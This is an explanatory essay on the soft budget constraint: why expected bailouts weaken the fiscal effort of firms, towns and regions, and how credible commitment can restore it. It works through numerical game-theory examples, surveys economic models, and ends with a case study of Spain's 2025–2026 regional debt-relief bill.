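# The soft budget constraint: why expected bailouts weaken local effort and how commitment can restore it

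## What a soft budget constraint is

A soft budget constraint exists when an organisation expects someone else to cover its deficits and behaves accordingly. An organisation faces a hard budget constraint when it knows that nobody will cover them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" in the 1970s to describe state-owned firms under socialism, and economists have since applied it to banks, hospitals and whole countries. It also fits local governments, which may borrow heavily or leave taxes uncollected because their leaders believe that the national or state government will pay when the money runs out.

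Governments often announce that they will not rescue a town that overspends. The announcement has no effect unless the town's leaders believe it, and they have good reason to consider what the government would actually do in a crisis. Much of the theory concerns the gap between the announcement and the government's later choice.

### Firms that could not fail

In 1968 Hungary's communist government began a reform, the New Economic Mechanism, which replaced most of the planners' detailed output orders with an instruction to make profits. Yet firms that lost money year after year almost never closed. When a firm ran short, the state gave it a subsidy, let it postpone its taxes, rescheduled its loans, or found it a new loan on easy terms. Kornai reports in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that an average of only 26 enterprises a year closed in the entire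 country between 1976 and 1982, many of them for non-financial reasons.

The term "soft budget constraint" plays on the textbook "budget constraint", the rule that a household or firm cannot spend more than it has, earns and can borrow against future earnings. This rule was not strictly enforced on Hungarian state firms. Kornai (2012), in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, describes loss-making firms whose managers did not fear collapse because they could count on the authorities above them. He first presented the idea in lectures in Stockholm in 1976, according to Guriev (2017) in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*. The term appeared in print in 1979, when *Econometrica* published Kornai's 1978 address to the Econometric Society, and he developed the idea fully in his 1980 book *Economics of Shortage*.

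Kornai wanted the idea to explain the constant shortages of nearly everything in the socialist countries. A firm whose losses the state absorbs has little reason to buy less steel when the price rises, as a firm that has to cover its costs would. It goes on asking for steel, workers and investment money as long as these help it to produce more. If most firms behave like this, their combined demand exceeds supply, and the shortages spread from factories to shops. The economist Gérard Roland, in an appreciation that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*, describes enterprises "barely responsive to price variations".

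Careless firms alone are not enough to cause general shortage, because if prices could rise freely, much of the excess demand would become inflation instead of queues. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, argued that softness weakens firms' response to prices and wastes resources, but that it may create excess demand only "under certain conditions". The article examined Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the socialist countries that had gone furthest with market reforms, and observed that mixed economies had a milder form of the same problem.

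Kornai's 1980 book attributed the state's rescues of firms solely to paternalism, because the state had created its firms and looked after them as a parent would. Kornai later explained that he had censored himself to get the book past the Hungarian authorities. The deeper cause, he said, was the Communist Party's monopoly of power, which he left for *The Socialist System* in 1992. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that stronger forces than paternalism lay behind the rescues. This dispute concerns one historical case, and economists have since found many other motives for rescue in other settings. According to Roland's (2018) dictionary entry, *Soft Budget Constraint*, they came to treat the concept mostly as a problem of incentives over time: an investor would like to commit to refusing a bailout but later decides to grant one.

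### Two organisations and an expectation

Kornai, Roland and the economist Eric Maskin gave the general definition in 2003, in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*. It describes a budget-constrained organisation, which has to meet its spending out of its own resources and would have to shrink or close if a deficit persisted and nobody helped. A supporting organisation stands ready to cover all or part of the deficit. The budget-constrained organisation expects this help, and the expectation affects what it does.

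Help counts whether it comes as a cash grant, a cheap loan, debt relief, or a tax office that stops chasing arrears. People most often overlook the expectation of help. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, calls the soft budget constraint "a mental phenomenon" and objects to readers who treat any rescue as an instance of it. Suppose a town's main employer burns down, the town cannot pay its staff, and the national government steps in with a grant that nobody at the town hall had imagined possible. The town had already made all its spending decisions without expecting the grant, so its budget constraint was hard at the time and the grant cannot have made those decisions careless.

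A mayor may feel sure of a rescue that the national government does not intend to provide. By Kornai's account, the town's budget constraint is still soft, because a mistaken belief changes behaviour just as a correct one does. It stays soft until the government refuses to help.

Even an unexpected rescue may do harm later, because other towns watch it. Kornai (2014) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that single bailouts do not create the syndrome, which develops once people come to expect rescue. Hungary's hospitals show how that might happen. In 1996 the state rescued 38 indebted hospitals, and the number in trouble fell for a while and then rose again. In 2002 it rescued 30 hospitals, including 16 that had received money in 1996. Kornai also followed 42 hospitals that were in financial trouble in mid-2002 and found that none closed before 2007, when the authorities shut or merged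 five.

Kornai concludes that the hospitals had learned to count on the state. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit underfunding. If the state's payments never covered the cost of treating patients, the hospitals would have kept asking for more money however hard their directors tried to save. Repeated rescues show that a supporting organisation exists, but they do not by themselves show that anyone tried less because of it.

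Kornai treats the softness of a budget constraint as the probability, from 0 to 1, that an organisation's leaders assign to being rescued. A town whose treasurer sees about a 50% chance of a bailout has a softer constraint than one whose treasurer sees a 5% chance, even if neither town ever has a crisis.

### Why bought insurance is different

When a town insures its buildings against flood and the insurer pays for a new school roof, the payout does not soften the town's budget constraint, even though the town expected someone else to cover the loss. The town bought this cover with annual premiums that reflected the risk, and it paid them from its own revenue. Its income therefore covered its costs, including the insurance.

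A town that counts on a rescue pays no premium for it. Its residents pay national taxes, some of which may fund rescues, but they pay the same whether their council is careful or reckless. Kornai compared the socialist state to an insurance company that covered every loss in full and without conditions, and he pointed out that its policyholders have no reason to avoid damage.

Insurers face a version of this problem, which economists call moral hazard. People tend to take less care when they do not bear the full cost of failure. They need not be dishonest; a driver with full cover may simply take a little less care over where to park. But an insurer knows in advance that it will have to pay, so it can charge risky customers more, leave them with part of each loss, or inspect the premises before it signs. A government that has promised never to pay has set no such terms, but it ends up paying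 anyway.

Some arrangements fall between insurance and a soft budget constraint. If a national government ran a fund for towns in distress and based each town's contribution on its own risk of failure, the fund would be close to real insurance. If every town paid the same contribution regardless of risk, the towns' budget constraints would be softer, because a town could take on more risk at the other towns' expense.

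### A town cannot go out of business

The 2003 definition refers to organisations that would otherwise shrink or close, such as a bankrupt firm whose machines would be auctioned. An insolvent town does not close in this way, because its streets, schools and residents remain and somebody has to run it. Its survival therefore does not by itself show that it has a soft budget constraint.

A town council continues to exist whether its budget constraint is hard or soft, so its survival doesn't show which kind it has. The difference lies in who pays for a deficit and in what the council expected when it drew up its budget. Under a hard constraint, the town's residents pay higher taxes or lose services, its staff lose jobs or wages, and its creditors lose part of what they lent. Under a soft constraint, taxpayers elsewhere pay for some or all of the deficit. Kornai lists local governments among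 the organisations that others rescue, along with firms, banks, hospitals and national governments. Hungary's central government bailed out local governments in 2012.

Even when no one rescues the town, its failure harms people elsewhere. Suppliers in the next town go unpaid, and lenders may grow nervous about other municipalities. These effects, which economists call spillovers, are one reason a superior government, the higher tier that could pay for a rescue, may find it hard not to help.

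### Before and after

Economists use *ex ante* to mean before the local government has acted and *ex post* to mean after the deficit has appeared. The same government can sincerely want different things at these two times.

Guriev describes the problem with a lender and a borrower. At the outset, the lender wants to be tough so that the borrower works hard to avoid failure. If the borrower fails anyway, the old loan is sunk, and the lender need only consider whether new money or easier terms would bring back more than they cost. Often they would, so the lender gives way. Because the borrower can foresee this from the start, the lender's threats have little effect.

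Economists call a promise credible if the person who made it would still want to keep it when the time came. A finance minister's promise not to grant bailouts can be sincere without being credible, because three years later refusing one may have become the worse option.

One remedy is commitment, an arrangement that makes the later choice impossible or not worth making. Kornai uses the standard illustration, Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer onto the rocks. Rather than rely on willpower, he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to pull the ropes tighter if he begged for release. Kornai remarks that politicians seldom bind themselves in this way, because they like to stay free to act as they choose.

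Game theorists study choices that depend on what other people will choose. They use a method called backward induction to work out which promises are credible. They start by asking what the person with the last move would do, given the costs at that point. Then they ask what the previous player would do, anticipating that choice, and so on back to the first move. A promise made at the start affects the result only if it changes the costs at the end. The method assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and thinks through the whole sequence. That is a demanding assumption for a busy town council, but a council can also judge whether a promise is credible from what happened to a neighboring town.

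Most superior governments face the same towns year after year, so they also have to weigh this year's costs against later ones. The discount factor, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's costs relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a cost of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same cost a year later counts as 8.1. A cost of 10 every year, starting this year, adds up to 10/(1 − δ), which is 100. If δ is 0.5, the same series adds up to only 20. A government that expects to lose the next election may well behave as if its δ were low.

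### A town, a superior government and four steps

Take one town and the superior government above it. In any year, events run in this order:

1. The superior government promises not to rescue the town.
2. The town chooses whether to make an effort, meaning costly action such as collecting taxes properly or holding down spending.
3. A financial crisis comes, or it does not.
4. If there is a crisis, the superior government decides whether to rescue the town.

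Effort costs the town 1 unit of money. The size of the unit doesn't matter, only the proportions between the amounts. The risk of a crisis in a given year is 40% without effort and 10% with it. A crisis without a rescue costs the town 5, in lost services and higher taxes, and costs everyone outside the town 12. The superior government answers to those outsiders and counts their loss as its own. A rescue costs the superior government 10 and prevents both losses.

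| Town's effort | Crisis | Superior government | Cost to the town | Cost to the superior government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | nothing to decide | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | rescues | 1 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | refuses | 6 | 12 |
| No | No | nothing to decide | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | rescues | 0 | 10 |
| No | Yes | refuses | 5 | 12 |

The example simplifies by making both effort and the rescue all or nothing, whereas real rescues usually leave the town with some of the bill. It also assumes that both sides know all the numbers and that the superior government ignores the town's own loss of 5 when it adds up its costs. If it cared about that loss, refusing a rescue would look even worse.

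The town's constraint is softer the higher the probability, *p*, that its leaders assign to a rescue at step four. It is hard if *p* is 0 and as soft as it can be if *p* is 1. The superior government's promise at step one is an attempt to lower *p* before the town chooses its effort at step two. But the promise does not change the payoffs in the table. Once a crisis has come, the superior government pays 10 or loses 12, whatever it promised and whether or not the town tried.

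## Why the superior government pays when a crisis comes

### The last move

Backward induction starts at step four of the example, where a rescue costs the superior government 10 and refusal costs it 12, so it pays. A council that knows both numbers will set *p* at 1, and the promise at step one will not affect the council's choice at step two.

Any government that faces a crisis once can be analyzed with the same comparison between the cost of a rescue now and the cost of refusing now, ignoring whatever anyone spent or said earlier. In the example, the two costs differ by only 2. If outsiders stood to lose 9 instead of 12, perhaps because the town's suppliers had insured themselves against late payment, the superior government would refuse, and the council would believe the same promise. Estimating the two costs is therefore a better way to judge a no-rescue pledge than studying its wording.

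Councils rarely know the numbers this well. Suppose the council knows that a rescue costs 10 but thinks that outsiders could lose anything from 8 to 14, with every value equally likely. Two-thirds of that range lies above 10, so the council should put the chance of a rescue at about 67%. The constraint is already fairly soft in Kornai's sense before the superior government has said or done anything.

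The test leaves out one consequence of this year's choice, its effect on what the town and its neighbours do in later years. A government that considers only the present crisis compares only 10 and 12.

### Paying part of the bill

Most governments can also choose how much to pay. Write *G* for the town's deficit and *x* for the superior government's payment towards it. Paying hurts, and it hurts more with each unit: the first million may come out of a reserve, but the fiftieth means higher taxes or closed libraries somewhere else. The unpaid part of the deficit, *G* − *x*, hurts too, and in the same accelerating way, since a small gap delays some invoices while a large one shuts clinics. A simple way to write this down is to let the superior government choose *x* to minimise

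(κ/2)*x*² + (χ/2)(*G* − *x*)²

where κ (kappa) measures how painful it finds paying and χ (chi) how painful it finds the gap. Raising *x* by a small amount adds κ*x* to the first cost and takes χ(*G* − *x*) off the second. The government should go on paying until the two are equal, so κ*x* = χ(*G* − *x*), and therefore

*x* = χ*G*/(κ + χ).

The superior government's marginal rescue rate, the share of each extra unit of deficit that it covers, is *m* = χ/(κ + χ). With κ = 1 and χ = 3, *m* is 0.75, so the government pays 7.5 toward a deficit of 10. Its total cost is then 37.5, compared with 50 if it paid everything and 150 if it paid nothing. A government that puts nine times as much weight on paying as on the gap (κ = 9, χ = 1) still covers a tenth of the deficit.

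With these costs, the superior government covers at least part of the gap whenever χ is above zero, because the first unit it pays costs it almost nothing and the gap does the most harm when none of it is covered. The town then bears only 1 − *m* of each extra unit of deficit, so it has less reason to avoid one.

The squared terms simplify the sums but make the rescue exactly proportional to the deficit, which is less realistic. Suppose that any rescue, however small, adds 4.5 to the government's losses, through parliamentary time and embarrassment. With κ = 1 and χ = 3, the best rescue reduces its other losses by 1.125*G*², so it will act only when the deficit exceeds 2. A town with a deficit of 1.9 gets nothing and bears the full 1.9. A town with a deficit of 2.1 gets 1.575 and bears about 0.5, so a council just below the threshold gains by increasing its deficit.

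### A project not worth starting and worth finishing

Ministers often know at the outset that they would rather not pay later. The standard account of how they end up paying comes from Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin's 1995 article *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, which is about a bank and its borrowers. A simple numerical example can illustrate the argument.

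1. A borrower asks the bank for 1 unit of money. The borrower knows whether the project is good or poor, and the bank does not.
2. The bank lends the 1.
3. A good project finishes and returns, say, 1.3. A poor one is only half done, and it will return nothing unless the bank lends 1 more.
4. The bank decides whether to lend the second 1.
5. A poor project, once finished, returns 1.5.

A poor project costs 2 and returns 1.5, so the bank should never have started it. But at step four the bank has already spent the first 1 and cannot recover it. It loses 1 if it stops, but only 0.5 overall if it spends another 1 and collects 1.5. So the bank finishes the project, and a borrower who enjoys running projects and foresees this will apply for the loan.

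If the bank could bind itself to stop at step four, the owners of poor projects would expect an embarrassing closure and would stay at home. The bank would lend only to good projects and earn 0.3 on each. Without that power it earns 0.3 on the good ones and loses 0.5 on the poor ones, and it breaks even only if at least 62.5% of applicants have good projects. If half of them do, it loses 0.1 on the average loan and would do better to lend to nobody. Borrowers who would never have needed a second loan then go without a first. (Dewatripont and Maskin went on to argue that splitting the loan among several lenders makes the second payment less attractive.)

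A half-built tramway fits the model closely. The state has put in its share, the city has run out of money, and the cheapest way to get any trams is for the state to pay again. In the running example, the superior government has no earlier investment to save and pays to avoid harm rather than to earn a return. But in both cases, paying is worthwhile only once the project or crisis is under way.

### Motives, and the traces they leave

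A half-finished investment is only one reason to pay. Kornai, Maskin and Roland discussed several others in their 2003 survey. The motive matters because a measure that weakens one may not affect the others.

If the superior government pays to protect money it has already invested, it would rescue places where it has lent money or co-financed projects, and it would pay no more than finishing the project would return. A town that had never received state money would get none in a crisis.

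A paternal government, by contrast, counts the town's own loss of 5 as well as the outsiders' 12, so refusing would mean a loss of 17, and it would pay up to that amount to avoid it. It would help even poor and remote places whose failure hardly affects anyone else. It would probably also supervise the places it helps, as a parent would.

An official who fears blame may rescue a town even when refusing would be better for the public. Suppose the public loses 10 from a rescue and only 8 from a refusal. The official who approved the town's last three budgets would also lose the equivalent of 3 in career terms if it collapsed. Counting both losses, refusal comes to 11, so the official finds the money. Such rescues tend to be quiet, like a loan rolled over or a tax debt left uncollected, because a public grant would draw attention to the official's mistake. They should become rarer after the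 official moves on.

If officials take a share of the rescue money, we would expect payments to go to councils with well-connected contractors, regardless of need, and to shrink when auditors start publishing their findings. Of the motives for government bailouts, economists have worked out votes and spillovers most fully, and each has its own model.

The motives also overlap. A large city usually has many voters, many creditors and a lot of state money in its projects, so almost any motive could explain its rescue. A small town full of undecided voters, or a large one that always votes the same way, is more informative because the motives would lead to different decisions about whether to rescue it.

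### Votes

The economist Timothy Goodspeed's *Bailouts in a Federation* (2002) models regions that borrow in one period and a national government that hands out grants in the next, partly to help its own re-election. In this model, a rescue can occur without any region defaulting.

Two regions each collect 10 in taxes, and the national government has 20 to share between them. Voters reward it for public spending in their region, but each extra unit wins fewer votes as spending rises (support might grow with the logarithm of spending, for example). If voters in both regions respond equally, the government does best by equalising spending, so each region gets a grant of 10 and spends 20. If region A borrowed 4 in the first period and must now repay it, A has only 6 of its own left to spend. The government again equalises spending, now at 18 each, by giving A a grant of 12 and B a grant of 8.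 A's grant has risen by 2, half of its debt, and B's has fallen by 2 although B borrowed nothing. This bailout requires no explicit decision to rescue A, because it results from the government allocating grants to win the most votes.

In this example, political favour raises A's grant but lowers the share of its debt that the government covers. If A's voters respond twice as strongly as B's, the government sets A's spending at twice B's. A's grant is then 16.7 without the debt and 18 with it. Both grants are far larger than before, but the increase caused by the debt covers only a third of it, because a region that gets two-thirds of all spending also bears two-thirds of any loss. A large grant therefore does not imply a high marginal rescue rate, and an observer who looks only at grants may pick the wrong region as the one with the soft constraint.

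The vote motive is weaker if people in region B notice and resent paying, or if the government funds its grants with national taxes, which A's residents also pay. Unlike the other motives, it varies with the electoral map and calendar. If a change of government changes which regions get help while the regions' finances stay the same, votes are the most likely reason.

### Spillovers and the size of the town

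When one town vaccinates its children or cleans its water, people in the next town benefit too. *Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin 1997) models this spillover in a three-stage game. First, the superior government offers matching grants, which pay a share of whatever a local government spends on such services. The rate is set so that a local government expecting no further money would spend the efficient amount. Local governments then choose their spending. Finally, the superior government sees their choices and may add money taken from national services. It does so for the benefit of people living outside the locality, which is also the assumption behind the 12 in the running example.

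Working backwards, Wildasin found that a locality gets extra money only if it spends far less than the efficient amount. Below that threshold, the extra money shrinks as the locality contributes more. In the version of the model where people value national services at a constant rate, it shrinks so fast that the locality ends up with the same services whether it contributes a little or nothing, so a council contributes either everything or nothing.

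A rescue also leaves residents with less than they would have bought for themselves, because the superior government provides only what outsiders care about. A town that badly wants good schools will not let them decay to attract a rescue that restores only half of them. So the budget constraint is soft only if the superior government would pay for a rescue and the locality would be better off relying on it.

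Wildasin put numbers on both conditions in simulations where a locality could hold from 1% to 50% of the national population.

| Strength of spillovers | Smallest locality that would get a rescue | Smallest locality that would gain from one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 34% | none, even at 50% |
| Medium | 21% | 34% or 41%, or none if residents value the service highly |
| Strong | 7% | 16% to 20%, higher if residents value the service more |

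Large places do better at both steps, so the simulations support the idea that a local government can be "too big to fail". Wildasin concluded that splitting the public sector into small units may harden budgets and that merging small jurisdictions may soften them. But even in the most favourable case, a locality needs a sixth of the country's population before a rescue is worth having. Ontario and Quebec, which Wildasin mentions as heavily indebted provinces with about a quarter of Canada's population each, are that big, but hardly any town is. The model also covers only the case where one locality abandons fiscal discipline while all the others maintain it, so it shows when a disciplined system breaks down but not what happens afterwards.

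Nine years later, *Size and soft budget constraints* (Crivelli and Staal, 2006) used much the same sequence of moves but reached the opposite result. In its model, the superior government is more willing to rescue small districts than large ones, and for the benefit functions examined, small districts are also more eager to be rescued.

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the harm to outsiders grows with the size of the town that fails. Suppose a second town is twice the size of the first and otherwise the same, so that rescuing it costs 20 instead of 10. If the harm from its failure also doubles, from 12 to 24, the superior government still pays. If the harm more than doubles, to 30, the case for a rescue is stronger. If the harm stays at 12, the government refuses, because the rescue would cost more than the harm it prevents.

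In Wildasin's model, the harm to outsiders more than doubles when a district's population doubles. Outsiders benefit from the total number of people who get the service, and each addition to the total is worth a little less than the one before. Losing a small town's contribution barely changes the total, while losing a large city's reduces it enough to harm outsiders seriously. In Crivelli and Staal's main model, harm does not grow with population. An outsider gets the same benefit from a well-run health service in a district of ten thousand people as from one in a district of a million, though the second costs a hundred times as much to provide. Small districts are therefore cheaper to help. Take a country of 100 people where outsiders value a district's services half as much as its residents do, with a logarithmic benefit, a cost of 2 per resident for each unit and no fixed costs. The superior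 government would supply 1.5 units per resident to a district of 10 people that provided nothing itself, 0.25 to a district of 20, and none to a district of 25 or more.

Crivelli and Staal address this objection in an appendix, where they let spillovers grow in proportion to population. They present their main results as robust to the change. The results for local governments do hold under some conditions, because small districts still want a rescue more than large ones do. But the amount per resident that the superior government would provide no longer depends on the district's size. Since each rescue also carries fixed costs, the superior government would, if anything, be more reluctant to rescue a small district than a large one.

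In practice, then, the effect of a region's size on its chance of rescue depends on how the harm spreads. Losses to lenders and suppliers grow with the sums owed, and panic among lenders may grow even faster, which makes rescue more likely for large regions. But a principle that no part of the country may fall below a certain standard is breached as badly by a small region as by a large one. Crivelli and Staal's own leading example rests on such a principle. In 1992 Germany's federal court supported claims for federal help by Bremen and Saarland, the two smallest states by population, on the constitutional principle of uniform living conditions. Pennsylvania's legislature, by contrast, gave a spillover argument when it created an authority to oversee Philadelphia's finances in 1991. The act declared that a fiscal emergency in a city of the first class, a category that included only Philadelphia,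 harms citizens elsewhere in the state.

The two sides' cases are hard to weigh against each other. Wildasin points to New York in the 1970s and to the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. Crivelli and Staal point to southern Italy, where the national government covered health deficits of about 15% in small, poor regions in the early 1990s, and to Argentina, where seven of the provinces rescued in the 1990s together held less than 13% of the population. They leave out general rescues, such as Mexico's after its 1994 financial crisis and Brazil's in 1993 and 1997. They also leave out Philadelphia, because its residents bore most of the cost through a higher sales tax, reduced services and a wage freeze for city workers.

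The best evidence that small places are more likely to be rescued is a statistical study of Sweden by Matz Dahlberg and Per Pettersson-Lidbom. Between 1974 and 1992, Swedish law allowed the national government to make discretionary payments to municipalities in distress, and larger and denser municipalities received fewer of them. This does not show that smallness itself attracts rescue, because small places are often poor and often have more than their share of political weight. Argentina, for instance, gives every province the same number of senators, so a government short of senate votes can buy them most cheaply in the smallest provinces.

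### Is the broken promise the core of the problem?

In every model so far except the vote model, the government ends up doing something it would have liked to rule out beforehand. Many economists equate the soft budget constraint with this failure of commitment. Crivelli and Staal call the inability to commit typical of bailouts, and in their model the superior government keeps paying even though it would be better off if it could commit to not paying.

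Kornai focused on why the state wanted to save the firm at all, and he looked for the answer in paternalism and party rule. He thought a model that starts with a bank facing a half-finished project left out this more interesting question.

The two views can both be true of the same rescue. Paternalism, blame and spillovers help determine how much refusing would hurt the government at step four. The commitment account takes that harm as its starting point and explains why a government that would prefer to refuse cannot convince its towns that it will. A paternal government that counts the town's 5 in its own calculation has a stronger incentive to pay, so it has more need of a binding commitment if it wants its towns to be careful.

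A third account fits less easily with the others because it involves no broken promise. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) describes a politician who wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, since grateful workers vote. The firm's managers want profit, so the politician pays them a subsidy from public funds to keep the extra workers, and they may also pay the politician bribes. The same reasoning can be applied to a council that keeps surplus staff at a cost of 4, where a minister expects those jobs to bring electoral support worth 3. Because the cost is spread over many taxpayers, the minister loses only half a unit of support for each unit of subsidy. A grant of 4 therefore loses the minister 2 units of support and gains 3.

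This minister wants to pay the grant both before the council hires anyone and after the bill arrives, because it buys something the minister values. The minister would therefore decline to sign a binding no-rescue law. Such a law is the wrong remedy here, or at least one that the politicians concerned will never adopt. Two changes would help more: making subsidies politically damaging, for instance by making them visible, or taking the jobs out of politicians' control.

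The accounts can sometimes be told apart by what politicians do in calm years. A government with a commitment problem has reason to look for ways to bind itself, and it will regret a rescue and may try to disguise it. A government that is buying support has no reason to bind itself or hide the payment. It will often announce the payment, and it may pay even when there is no crisis. This evidence is imperfect, since a politician can adopt a no-rescue rule for show, and one who sincerely wants such a rule can fail to get it through parliament. Spain is a recent case in which most of the steps were public.

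### Spain's regional debts

Since the financial crisis, many of Spain's regions have borrowed from a national government fund, the Fondo de Liquidez Autonómico, while others have borrowed on the markets. In November 2023 the Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, needed other parties' votes to become prime minister again. As part of a deal with Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya (ERC), a Catalan pro-independence party, the Socialists agreed to cancel 20% of Catalonia's debt to the fund. *La quita de deuda autonómica cae junto a otras 49 leyes*, by the journalist Elia (2026), traces what happened to that promise.

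The government later extended the offer to every region except Navarre and the Basque Country, which have their own tax arrangements. The state would take over €83.3 billion of regional debt, including debt that regions had raised on the markets. Andalusia would get the most, €18.8 billion, ahead of Catalonia with €17.1 billion and Valencia with €11.2 billion. Spain's total public debt would stay the same, but national taxpayers would owe what regional taxpayers had owed before. The finance ministry expected the regions to save about €6.7 billion in interest.

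The cabinet sent the bill to parliament in December 2025. In July 2026 the two main parties of the right, the People's Party (PP) and Vox, each moved to reject it outright (Europa Press, *PP y Vox buscan frenar en el Congreso la ley*, 2026). Parliament defeated the motions by 178 to 170. *El Gobierno y sus socios se unen para frenar el intento* (Ríos, 2026) reports that Junts, another Catalan pro-independence party, sided with the government, and that under the bill a region would have had to ask the state to take over its debt. In September the government was still negotiating the text with ERC and Junts (Qué!, *La condonación de deuda autonómica encalla en el Congreso*, 2026). Sánchez called an early election, parliament dissolved on 6 October, and the bill lapsed. Any new attempt has to begin the procedure again, according to *El adelanto electoral tumba la quita de 83.252 millones de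 deuda autonómica* (Economía Digital, 2026).

In the election of 29 November, the PP won 132 seats and Vox 52, which together make a majority in the 350-seat chamber, according to the nearly complete count in Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). The new parliament is due to meet on 23 December. The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, will become prime minister if the two parties reach a deal, which PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026) describes as widely expected. At the beginning of December 2026, the state has absorbed none of the €83.3 billion, and the parties expected to take power tried to block the bill.

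Vote-seeking fits this history best, though in an unusual form. In Goodspeed's account, the government seeks voters' support, whereas Sánchez needed the votes of members of parliament, and the relief began as a concession to win a few of them. No region was about to collapse when it came, which is evidence against spillovers as the trigger. The case also bears little resemblance to a government holding out and then giving way in an emergency. It is closer to the bargain that Shleifer and Vishny describe.

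The later extension to other regions makes the government's motive less clear. About four-fifths of the money would have gone outside Catalonia, which would have been a waste if the only aim was to pay ERC. The government said it wanted to correct imbalances left by the financial crisis and free regional money for other uses, an argument from fairness or perhaps paternalism. It may also have found a gift to one region impossible to defend in the others. Sunk cost explains part of the plan, because the state already held the fund's loans and may have doubted that they would be repaid on the original terms, but it cannot explain the offer to take over debts owed to private lenders.

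PP-run regional governments opposed the debt relief, according to El Salto's *El adelanto electoral deja en el aire la quita de deuda* (2026). A regional treasurer who cared only about the budget would have accepted it. Opponents also objected to how the plan divided the relief between regions, so some may have hoped for better terms, but party loyalty seems to have mattered a good deal. Local leaders also have elections to win, and a rescue is worth less to them if a rival party can claim the credit.

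The incoming government faces much the same regional debts but has different partners to satisfy. If it leaves the debts with the regions, that will strengthen the view that the 2023 relief was granted to secure a coalition. If it takes over a similar amount under another name, something more lasting than Sánchez's need for Catalan votes must be pushing Spanish governments to pay, and regional treasurers would be right to count on relief when they next borrow.

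## How much effort an expected rescue removes

### Where effort stops

A treasurer who counts on a rescue may borrow more, stop chasing unpaid taxes, or change nothing, depending on what care costs and how much it would save. In the running example, the town chooses at step two, before anyone knows whether a crisis will come, so it can rely only on *p*, the probability it assigns to a rescue.

Without effort, the town runs a 40% risk of losing 5 unless a rescue comes, so its expected cost is 2(1 − *p*). With effort, it pays 1 for certain and runs a 10% risk of the same loss, which comes to 1 + 0.5(1 − *p*). Effort is worth its price only if the drop of 30 percentage points in the risk saves the town at least 1:

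0.3 × 5 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 1

Effort saves the council at least as much as it costs when *p*, the chance of rescue, is no higher than 1/3. A council that expects no help saves 1.5 by spending 1, so it makes the effort. It still does so if it sees a 20% chance of rescue, because effort then saves 1.2. At a 40% chance, effort saves only 0.9 and the council stops, although it still thinks refusal is more likely than rescue. A finance minister who convinces the council that refusal is 60% likely therefore gets no more effort than one who promises to pay.

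The council that thought outsiders could lose anything from 8 to 14 in a crisis, and so put the chance of a rescue at about 67%, would make no effort. If it thought their loss lay between 6 and 12, only a third of the range would exceed the 10 that a rescue costs, and effort would be just about worthwhile.

The threshold depends on the town's own costs. It equals 1 minus the cost of effort divided by what effort would save a town with no hope of rescue, here 1 − 1/1.5, or 1/3. If effort cost 0.5 instead of 1, the town would keep trying until *p* reached 2/3. If a crisis cost the town 3 instead of 5, effort would save it only 0.9 even with no chance of rescue, so it would make no effort. A careless council is therefore weak evidence of a soft budget constraint, because some councils would be careless even under a hard one.

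Average effort across many towns falls smoothly as *p* rises, even though each council switches at its own sharp threshold. Suppose a hundred towns are identical except that their costs of effort are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. All of them try at *p* = 0, half at *p* = 0.5, and only 20 at *p* = 0.8.

### What the lost effort costs

Adding the town's yearly expected cost to the superior government's shows what is at stake.

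| Outcome | Cost to the town | Cost to the superior government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, rescue in a crisis | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Effort, no rescue | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| No effort, rescue in a crisis | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| No effort, no rescue | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The total cost is lowest, at 2.0, when the town takes care and gets help if it is unlucky. No plain promise reliably achieves this. If the superior government promises to pay, the town stops trying and the total rises to 4.0. If the government promises to refuse and then pays, the total may be 2.0 once, if the town believes the promise, but the town will not believe it next time.

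A superior government that could bind itself to refuse rescues would get the outcome in the second row. This outcome costs 0.7 a year more than the ideal because a careful town still occasionally has a crisis, and everyone then bears the full damage. It is 1.3 a year cheaper than the third row, the outcome backward induction gives when the government can't bind itself.

The town prefers the third row, where it pays nothing, to a believed refusal, where it pays 1.5. The superior government saves 2.8 a year if the town believes its refusal, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on binding itself. It gains nothing from refusing a town that has already decided not to try, and doing so leads to the fourth row, the worst of all, at least until the refusal changes what the town expects.

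### The manager's bonus

In *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, Schaffer (1989) traces the soft budget constraint to a failure of commitment. The center is the planning authority of a socialist economy, and the enterprise is a state firm whose manager hopes for a bonus.

In an invented example of the model, the bonus adds 4 to the manager's payoff and working hard subtracts 1. The centre announces that it will not help a firm that fails. If the manager works hard, the firm does well and its output is worth 10 to the centre. If the manager shirks, the firm fails unless the centre rescues it. A rescued firm is worth 6 to the centre after the cost of the subsidy, and a closed one is worth 3.

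Once the firm is failing, the centre gets 6 if it rescues the firm and 3 if it doesn't, so it pays the subsidy. The subsidy covers the firm's shortfall, so a manager who shirked still collects the bonus. The manager therefore gets 4 from shirking and 3 from working hard. If the centre could commit to refusing a rescue, the manager would get nothing from shirking and would work hard, and the centre would get 10 instead of 6.

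Hard work is worthwhile for this manager as long as 3 is at least 4*p*, so the manager keeps working hard until a rescue is 75% likely. The town stops making an effort at 33%, partly because its effort makes less difference, since a careful town can still have a crisis and a careless one often avoids it. Where luck has a large effect on budgets, as in a town that depends on one employer, even a fairly small chance of rescue may be enough to end effort.

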